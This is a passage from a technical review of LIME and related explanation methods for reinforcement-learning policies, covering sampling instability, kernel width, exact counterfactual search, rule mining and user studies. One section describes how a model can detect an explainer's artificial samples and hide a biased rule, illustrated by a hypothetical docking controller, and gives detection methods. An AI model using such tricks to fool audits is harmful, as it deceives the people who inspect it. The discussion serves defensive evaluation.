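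*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) removes LIME's kernel and instead draws samples close to the explained case. It attributes LIME's instability to tiny kernel weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate the fit. Its formula measures distance by the number of hidden patches, so at a kernel width of 0.25, an image with 10 of its 20 patches hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The lime package applies the same width to the cosine distance, which gives that image a weight of 0.50. The diagnosis therefore does not apply to the package's default kernel.

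Tan and colleagues compared the top 20 patches across ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs. With a width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while two versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400. The result for one version, GLIME-Binomial, is suspect because its formula implies that, at that width, it hides a given patch in only about one in nine million samples. For an image with 50 patches, 400 samples would almost certainly all be the unaltered photograph, and a ridge regression on identical images gives every patch the same weight. Unless their code departs from the formula, GLIME-Binomial's explanations are repeatable but don't show which patches matter.

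The other version, GLIME-Gauss, avoids this by adding normally distributed noise of the chosen size. For a policy with numerical inputs, this is the same direct sampling that gave a standard error of 0.04 in the docking example.

Tan and colleagues also prove a sample bound for GLIME-Binomial that is exponentially smaller than their bound for LIME. Both bounds give a number of samples that is sufficient but may not be necessary. For LIME without a penalty, *What does LIME really see in images?* proves a bound that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, rather than exponentially.

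Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable without improving it. *ITL-LIME* (2025) replaces random samples with real cases and reports a Jaccard index of 100% on every dataset, compared with 79% for LIME in one setting. An older method that uses real cases also scored 100%. These scores do not measure whether the selected inputs are the right ones. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), which compared explanations with the known workings of simple classifiers, LIME was the least stable method but the most accurate.

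These papers tested their remedies on classifiers, not on policies. In work on policies, Mern and colleagues state that small changes in the samples can give drastically different linear surrogates, but they do not measure this. Tappler and colleagues chose LIME because it was reasonably fast and gave promising results in their experiments. The remedies should transfer to policies because the standard error formula applies to any function. However, the number of samples required depends on how strongly the policy curves near the explained state.

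### Neighbouring states and time steps

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Their measure is the largest value, over all inputs s′ close to s, of

‖e(s) − e(s′)‖ / ‖s − s′‖

where e(s) is the list of importances for s. A search algorithm looks for the worst neighbour, with 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP and 200 for faster methods. They applied it to tabular classifiers and regression models, and to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Noise that barely changed the digit classifier's probabilities changed some explanations dramatically, and LIME was among the worst affected.

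For LIME, this ratio mixes the effect of moving the input with the effect of drawing new samples. If explanations from two runs on the same input differ by 0.03, the ratio for an input 0.01 away will be about 3, even if the model behaves the same way there. Searching for the neighbour with the largest ratio then favours unlucky draws. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report how much LIME's explanations varied when the input stayed fixed.

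A developer who plots surrogate weights over a docking approach can add the same set of noise values to every state, so that changes in the plot come from the policy's response to the new state rather than from different random samples. With enough samples, the limit from Agarwal and colleagues on how fast the weights can change also applies, and it does not get looser as the number of inputs grows.

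Explanations should sometimes change between neighbouring states. If a policy starts braking a vessel 40 metres from the quay, its explanations at 45 and 35 metres should differ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that an explanation used for debugging may have to follow such shifts, but argue that one meant to reveal something about the task should focus on inputs that matter throughout the neighbourhood. LIME's poor stability scores in XRL-Bench, which tested policies, may also include sampling error.

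### Choosing the kernel width automatically

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found in *OptiLIME* that a wider kernel raised the CSI but lowered R². In their method, the user sets a minimum R², such as 0.9, and the algorithm searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. Explaining a mortality model's predictions for two people took 123 and 147 seconds.

The trade-off arises partly because the CSI's intervals are too narrow when the kernel is narrow. Selecting the width automatically also prevents the user from deciding what size of change the weights describe. It would give different states different widths, so a developer could not tell whether a weight changed because the policy responds differently or because the neighbourhood grew. A safer approach is to choose the width to suit the question, keep it fixed across states, and repeat the explanation at half and double that width.

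### Models that treat artificial samples differently

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the maker of a biased classifier can hide the bias from both methods. The maker builds a model that detects whether an input is real or one of the explainer's artificial samples, and that makes biased decisions only on the real inputs. LIME fits its surrogate mostly to artificial inputs, so the explanation describes the harmless rule the model applies to them.

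Suppose a supplier wants to hide that its docking controller approaches too fast when the vessel is late. The controller lets the delay influence the speed only when the berth distance and the obstacle distance are consistent, as they always are on a real final approach. Otherwise, it follows a cautious rule based on distance alone. LIME changes the two distances independently, so nearly every sample triggers the cautious rule, and the delay gets a weight close to zero.

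A trained policy could produce a similarly misleading explanation without anyone intending it. As with the radar agent, training does not shape the policy's responses to impossible states. Let b be the berth distance and o the obstacle distance, and suppose they are always equal on the approach. The policies −b, −0.5b − 0.5o and 4b − 5o then give identical commands on every voyage and earn the same reward. If the policy is linear, each training update changes the weights of b and o by the same amount, because the two inputs are equal. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random initial value.

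LIME would correctly report weights of 4 and −5 for the last policy. These weights show what would happen if one sensor failed, but a seafarer who concluded from them that a greater berth distance raises the command would be wrong about every real approach. The supplier's controller has a hidden rule, whereas this policy's response to impossible states is an accident of how training began. The example shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. Zhou and colleagues cite related evidence from ordinary prediction models, where shuffling one input at a time can give highly misleading importance scores because the model has to extrapolate.

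The developer can compare the surrogate's output with the policy's on recorded states near the explained one. This would expose the supplier's controller, because the surrogate would miss the effect of the delay. It would not expose the policy 4b − 5o, whose surrogate is exact on recorded states too. To detect that policy, the developer can train several copies from different random starts and compare their explanations. If the copies steer alike but LIME ranks their inputs differently, the ranking reflects states that training never covered. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists changes to the model among the conditions for testing an explanation.

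Mern and colleagues avoid impossible states by simulating the policy forward from the current state. They group the simulated states by the action the policy takes in each, and repeat this at every step to build a tree of likely future actions. The tree describes a plan rather than the importance of each input.

### Exact search instead of a fitted model

*STACHE*, by Elashkin and Grumberg, avoids sampling error by not sampling. For a deterministic policy, it reports the connected region of states around the current one in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes to the state that would change the action.

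The user first describes the state as a list of discrete factors. Moving a numerical factor by one unit counts as one step, and so does replacing one category with another. The search then works outwards:

1. Put the current state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
3. If the action is the same as in the original state, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
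4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty, then keep the counterfactuals with the fewest steps.

The search checks nearer states before more distant ones, so it cannot miss a smaller change. A faster version stops after checking every state at the same distance as the first counterfactual it finds.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The factors are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. They compared a DQN agent before, halfway through and after training:

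| Agent | Taxi is at the passenger's location | Taxi has to drive south to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Drives into a wall, 9 states | Not reported |
| Half trained | Picks up the passenger, 3 states | Drives north, 1 state |
| Fully trained | Picks up the passenger, 3 states | Drives south, 125 states |

The trained agent's pickup region contains only states that differ in destination, as expected, since the destination should not affect a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changes the action. The region for driving south is large because that action suits many combinations of passenger and destination.

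The size of a region does not measure quality. The untrained agent's region for a useless action was three times as large as the trained agent's region for the correct one. In MiniGrid, a small grid world, a PPO agent's decision to move forward had a region of 16 states in one position and 2 in another. Elashkin and Grumberg call the second decision brittle, but any agent that has to turn will have states just before the turn. To tell a fault from a normal turning point, the developer has to know the right action in the neighbouring states.

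Exact search does not solve the problem of impossible states either. Only 404 of Taxi's 500 states are reachable, and the method also searches the other 96. The trained agent's pickup region covers three of the four destinations, so switching to the fourth must change the action. If the fourth is the passenger's own location, the passenger has already arrived and the episode is over, so the agent was never trained to act in that state.

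The method also depends on the user's choice of factors, because a different description of the same state gives different neighbours. In a continuous control task, the developer must also choose how finely to divide each input. Dividing each of the docking vessel's eight continuous inputs into 20 steps and keeping the contact flag would give 51 billion states. The faster version would need at most about 17,000 queries if the nearest counterfactual were five steps away, but up to 1.9 million if it were ten. The developer would also have to decide how large a change in the thruster commands counts as a new action, because the commands are continuous too and almost any step would change them slightly.

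## Rule mining and studies with people

A repeatable explanation is not necessarily useful. One group has used LIME's importances to find and correct bad decisions by trained agents. Other researchers have asked people to choose between models, find faults or predict actions with the help of explanations, but these studies have rarely used a linear surrogate of a policy.

### From local importances to rules

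Tappler and colleagues developed LEGIBLE, a method that describes an agent's decisions as if-then rules, extends the rules to similar situations and makes the agent follow them. They tested it on DQN agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving simulations. The Pac-Man states have 69 or 117 inputs, including the direction of the nearest pellet and whether a wall blocks each direction. The method works as follows:

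1. Run the agent for 600 episodes and record each state with the action it took.
2. Explain a sample of these decisions with LIME. For each input and action, add up the importances over the sample, with one total for taking the action and another for avoiding it.
3. Learn rules for taking and avoiding each action with RIPPER, an algorithm that builds a rule one condition at a time. RIPPER normally adds the condition with the highest information gain, which measures how well it separates the cases the rule should cover from the rest. LEGIBLE multiplies this gain by the input's total importance.
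4. Keep the rules that agree with the agent at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of cases.
5. Extend each rule with symmetries that the user supplies, such as rotating the maze by 90 degrees.
6. Enforce the extended rules during play. If they prescribe exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value among those the rules do not forbid.

One rule learned from a Pac-Man agent was to avoid going north if there is a wall to the north. To find such rules, RIPPER compares states where going north has the lowest Q-value with states where the agent went north. Suppose there are 100 of the former and 300 of the latter. A wall blocks the way north in 70 of the 100 and in none of the 300. The nearest pellet lies in some other direction in 95 of the 100 and in 30 of the 300. For a condition that holds in p of the 100 and n of the 300, the gain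 is

p × [log₂(p / (p + n)) − log₂(100 / 400)]

The gain is 140 for the wall and 152 for the pellet, so RIPPER on its own would start with the pellet. If LIME's total importances are 6 for the wall and 4 for the pellet's direction, the products of gain and importance are about 840 and 610, so LEGIBLE starts with the wall.

Rotating the maze turns this rule into "avoid going east if there is a wall to the east", and into matching rules for south and west. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and loses a point. The new rules therefore help an agent that has learned to avoid walls in one direction but not in the others.

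### What a total over many states hides

Adding up importances can cancel out real effects. In the earlier example with four bins, an input with the same slope everywhere got two negative and two positive weights, which add up to zero when states are spread evenly across the bins. LEGIBLE keeps separate totals for taking and avoiding an action, which would prevent this if positive weights went into one and negative weights into the other, but Tappler and colleagues do not define how the weights are split.

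Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the signs of the weights. They calculate a word's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across many texts. They then choose a few explanations for a person to read, each time adding the one whose words not yet covered have the highest total importance. For a docking voyage, one explanation could stand for hundreds of similar ones from open water, leaving room for some from near the quay. But because this step also ignores signs, it would count berth distance as covered by an open-water explanation even if berth distance had the opposite effect near the quay.

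LEGIBLE's totals are also the same in every context. Whether a ghost is scared, and therefore safe to eat, matters mainly when the ghost is close, but RIPPER multiplies the gain of that condition by the same total whether or not the rule already requires a nearby ghost. If the sample reflects how often situations occur, common ones also contribute more to the totals than rare ones, even though a rare encounter with a ghost may decide the game.

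### Rewards with and without the rules

Tappler and colleagues first tested each extended set of rules separately and kept those that significantly raised the reward. They then combined these sets one at a time, adding each only if it raised the reward further. The table shows the average rewards for five trained agents per environment.

| Environment | Original policy | With rules | Change | Trained twice as long |
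|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | +24% | 1,018.4 |
| Pac-Man, small, no capsules | 450.6 | 635.7 | +41% | 447.9 |
| Pac-Man, medium | 1,339.6 | 1,601.1 | +20% | 1,371.4 |
| Pac-Man, medium, no capsules | 840.9 | 1,050.2 | +25% | 789.4 |
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | +27% | 1,552.4 |
| Pac-Man, original size, no capsules | 784.8 | 1,194.8 | +52% | 796.4 |
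| Highway | 41.7 | 110.4 | +165% | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | +303% | 74.3 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 28.7 | +21% | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | +10% | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | +115% | 499.0 |

The rules raised the average reward in all 11 environments, and the gains were larger than those from doubling the training. The gain at the intersection is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. For the fast highway, the paper's text gives an improvement of 274%, but its averages imply 303%.

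The paper does not say whether the final rewards come from new episodes. If they come from the episodes used to select the rules, they are somewhat too high. This bias is unlikely to explain the Pac-Man gains, which are all more than four standard errors.

No experiment isolates LIME's contribution. The only ablation replaces the extended rules with random ones of similar length, which tests the symmetries. To test LIME, Tappler and colleagues would have needed to run the same method with every importance set to 1, or with the importances shuffled among the inputs. RIPPER learns from the agent's recorded decisions, so it might have found the wall rule without LIME. A programmer could also have written that rule by hand, and the paper does not report how much reward the agents would gain if only moves into walls were blocked.

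The random rules did better than LEGIBLE's in some driving tasks. On the fast highway, 20% of the random sets significantly raised the reward, compared with 12% of LEGIBLE's. Random sets also did better on the ordinary highway and when merging. In Pac-Man, they succeeded at most 4% of the time, compared with 8% to 16% for LEGIBLE. Tappler and colleagues did not combine the successful random sets, so it is unknown how much of the highway gain the combination would have matched.

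A higher reward would not show that LIME's importances were correct. Enforcing a rule changes the reward only by changing the agent's actions, which happens only if the policy was not already following the rule. The results show that LEGIBLE finds useful corrections, but not that LIME identified what the policy relied on.

The rules also helped explain a known fault in agents trained with PPO. Tappler and colleagues had noticed that these agents chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into ones that were not scared. In the small level, 78% of the PPO rules and 82% of the DQN rules included conditions about ghosts, but only 21% of the PPO rules included conditions about whether a ghost was scared, compared with 60% of the DQN rules. This suggests that the PPO agents paid too little attention to whether a ghost was dangerous.

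### The 2016 experiments with classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with people, but only on classifiers. In the first experiment, participants chose between two models that sorted texts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One had learned from newsgroup posts and relied on clues such as email headers. The other had learned from the same posts after the researchers removed many of those clues. The first model scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% versus 88.6%) but lower on websites about the same subjects (57.3% versus 69.0%), so anyone who relied on the held-out score would have picked the worse model.

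Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, all online workers with basic knowledge of religion. They saw explanations of six texts, each explanation showing up to six words, and most picked the better model. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes influential words until the prediction changes, and better still when the selection method described above chose the texts. There was no group without explanations, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done from the texts alone.

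In the second experiment, workers marked words that the worse model should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds of this, which took under 11 minutes in total, made the model much more accurate on the websites, which the workers had not seen and the model had not been trained on.

The third experiment used a deliberately flawed image classifier. Its 20 training photographs showed wolves only in snow and huskies only without it, so it learned to label an animal in snow as a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including one husky in snow and one wolf without snow, both misclassified. The students had all taken a course in machine learning. They answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

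| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the same students answered twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look without explanations. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier for comparison. If students had been just as likely to suspect a good classifier of using snow, the explanations would have made them more suspicious without helping them tell good models from bad ones.

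### Studies with agents

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed 133 people videos of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One agent was rewarded with the normal score, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Some participants saw randomly chosen scenes, while others saw varied scenes in which the best action's Q-value was far above the second-best action's. Half of each group also saw saliency maps.

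Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose which of two agents should play for them and received a small bonus if they picked the better one.

| Scenes | Saliency maps | Score for naming objects | Correct choice of agent | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
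| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Selecting the scenes helped much more than adding maps, which had no statistically significant benefit. With random scenes, maps may have made it harder to name the right objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test for a decline would have given about 0.035. But the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because with roughly 90 choices of agent per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Participants also made little use of the maps, mentioning them in fewer than a third of their justifications, even for the task of naming objects.

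Mishra and colleagues tested PolicyExplainer, their LIME-inspired interface, with ten computer science students, comparing its diagrams with an existing method that answers the same questions in text. The students read explanations of a taxi agent and said when they thought they understood. All ten rated the diagrams 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, and the diagrams also scored significantly higher than the text for trust and mental effort. Three HIV and vaccine researchers gave favourable feedback on a version that explained drug recommendations.

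The underlying decision trees matched the agents' actions at least 99% of the time, so the diagrams were probably accurate, but Mishra and colleagues did not test whether the students understood them. Another agent in the study, a robot with room for two boxes, only ever carried one. The students could explore its behaviour and ask the interface about it, and the researchers report that the answers helped the students understand the robot. The researchers could have counted how many students worked out the robot's rule, but they published only comments and ratings.

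Neither study tested the weights of a linear surrogate fitted to a policy. The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network's layers. PolicyExplainer uses a decision tree for the whole policy. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such weights either.

The closest recent work is *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which fits decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to all the states an agent visits and asks participants to work out the agent's action from the fitted model. These models describe the whole policy instead of one decision. The task tests what people learned about the agent only if the researchers score the answers against the original policy, because scoring them against the fitted model shows only whether people can read that model.

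### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

People judge an explanation partly by whether it matches how they would do the task. Suppose a docking policy slows the vessel because of a faulty heading reading, but a display shows the distance to the berth as the main reason. A seafarer would find this convincing, because slowing near the berth is sensible. An accurate display would list heading error first, which would look wrong to the seafarer, so it might get a lower rating even though it reveals the fault.

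*LIMEtree* (2020) introduces a tree-based alternative to LIME for classifiers. In its small pilot study, all eight participants found LIME's explanations easy or very easy to use and the trees difficult, but they answered 25% more questions correctly with the trees.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found the same mismatch with agents. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive or lose lives quickly, and asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from an explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time with videos of similar moments from training, and 22.5% with SARFA's saliency maps. For each method, people's ratings of how well they understood it did not correlate with their accuracy.

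Participants inferred goals from the maps, even though a map of the current inputs cannot be expected to reveal a goal. They most often thought the agent trying to lose lives was eating dots. A bar chart of surrogate weights could mislead people in the same way.

Explanations that improve understanding can also get unremarkable ratings. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested images that show how a game screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants who saw these images scored 1.65 on understanding the agents' strategies, compared with 0.8 for those who didn't, but they were no more satisfied, and their trust was no better matched to the agents' abilities.

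### Tasks with a right answer

One objective task is to predict the agent's next action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants watch ten seconds of play, then choose one of three possible next actions or say they don't know. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants made predictions first without and then with written explanations, some of which contained false statements. Including false explanations helps test whether people's accuracy depends on the explanation being correct.

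For surrogate weights, the test should use states near the one explained, because people can often guess the usual action from knowing the game. In the earlier tanh example, the narrow kernel gave x a weight of 2.33 and v a weight of 0.79, and the surrogate's output was 0.45. If v rises by 0.2, the surrogate predicts an action of 0.61 and the policy returns 0.60. If x rises by 0.5, the surrogate predicts an impossible action of 1.6 and the policy returns 0.96. Questions about both changes would show whether people can use the weights and know when to stop relying on them.

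A study could show a third of its participants the real weights, a third the same weights shuffled among the inputs, and a third no explanation. If participants rated the shuffled weights as highly as the real ones, their ratings would not measure fidelity. If they also predicted equally well with the shuffled weights, the real weights would not have helped them. The study would need about 350 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 70% correct, which is more than most of these studies collected.

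Finding a planted fault is closer to what developers do. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people looked for the causes of an agent's failures, about half of them with explanations. A test of LIME could use the Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained with extra pixels revealing an expert's action, along with their control agents.

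Participants would see LIME explanations for both sound and faulty agents and flag the ones they think used the extra pixels. The score should be the share of faulty agents flagged minus the share of sound agents flagged, so that flagging every agent would score zero.
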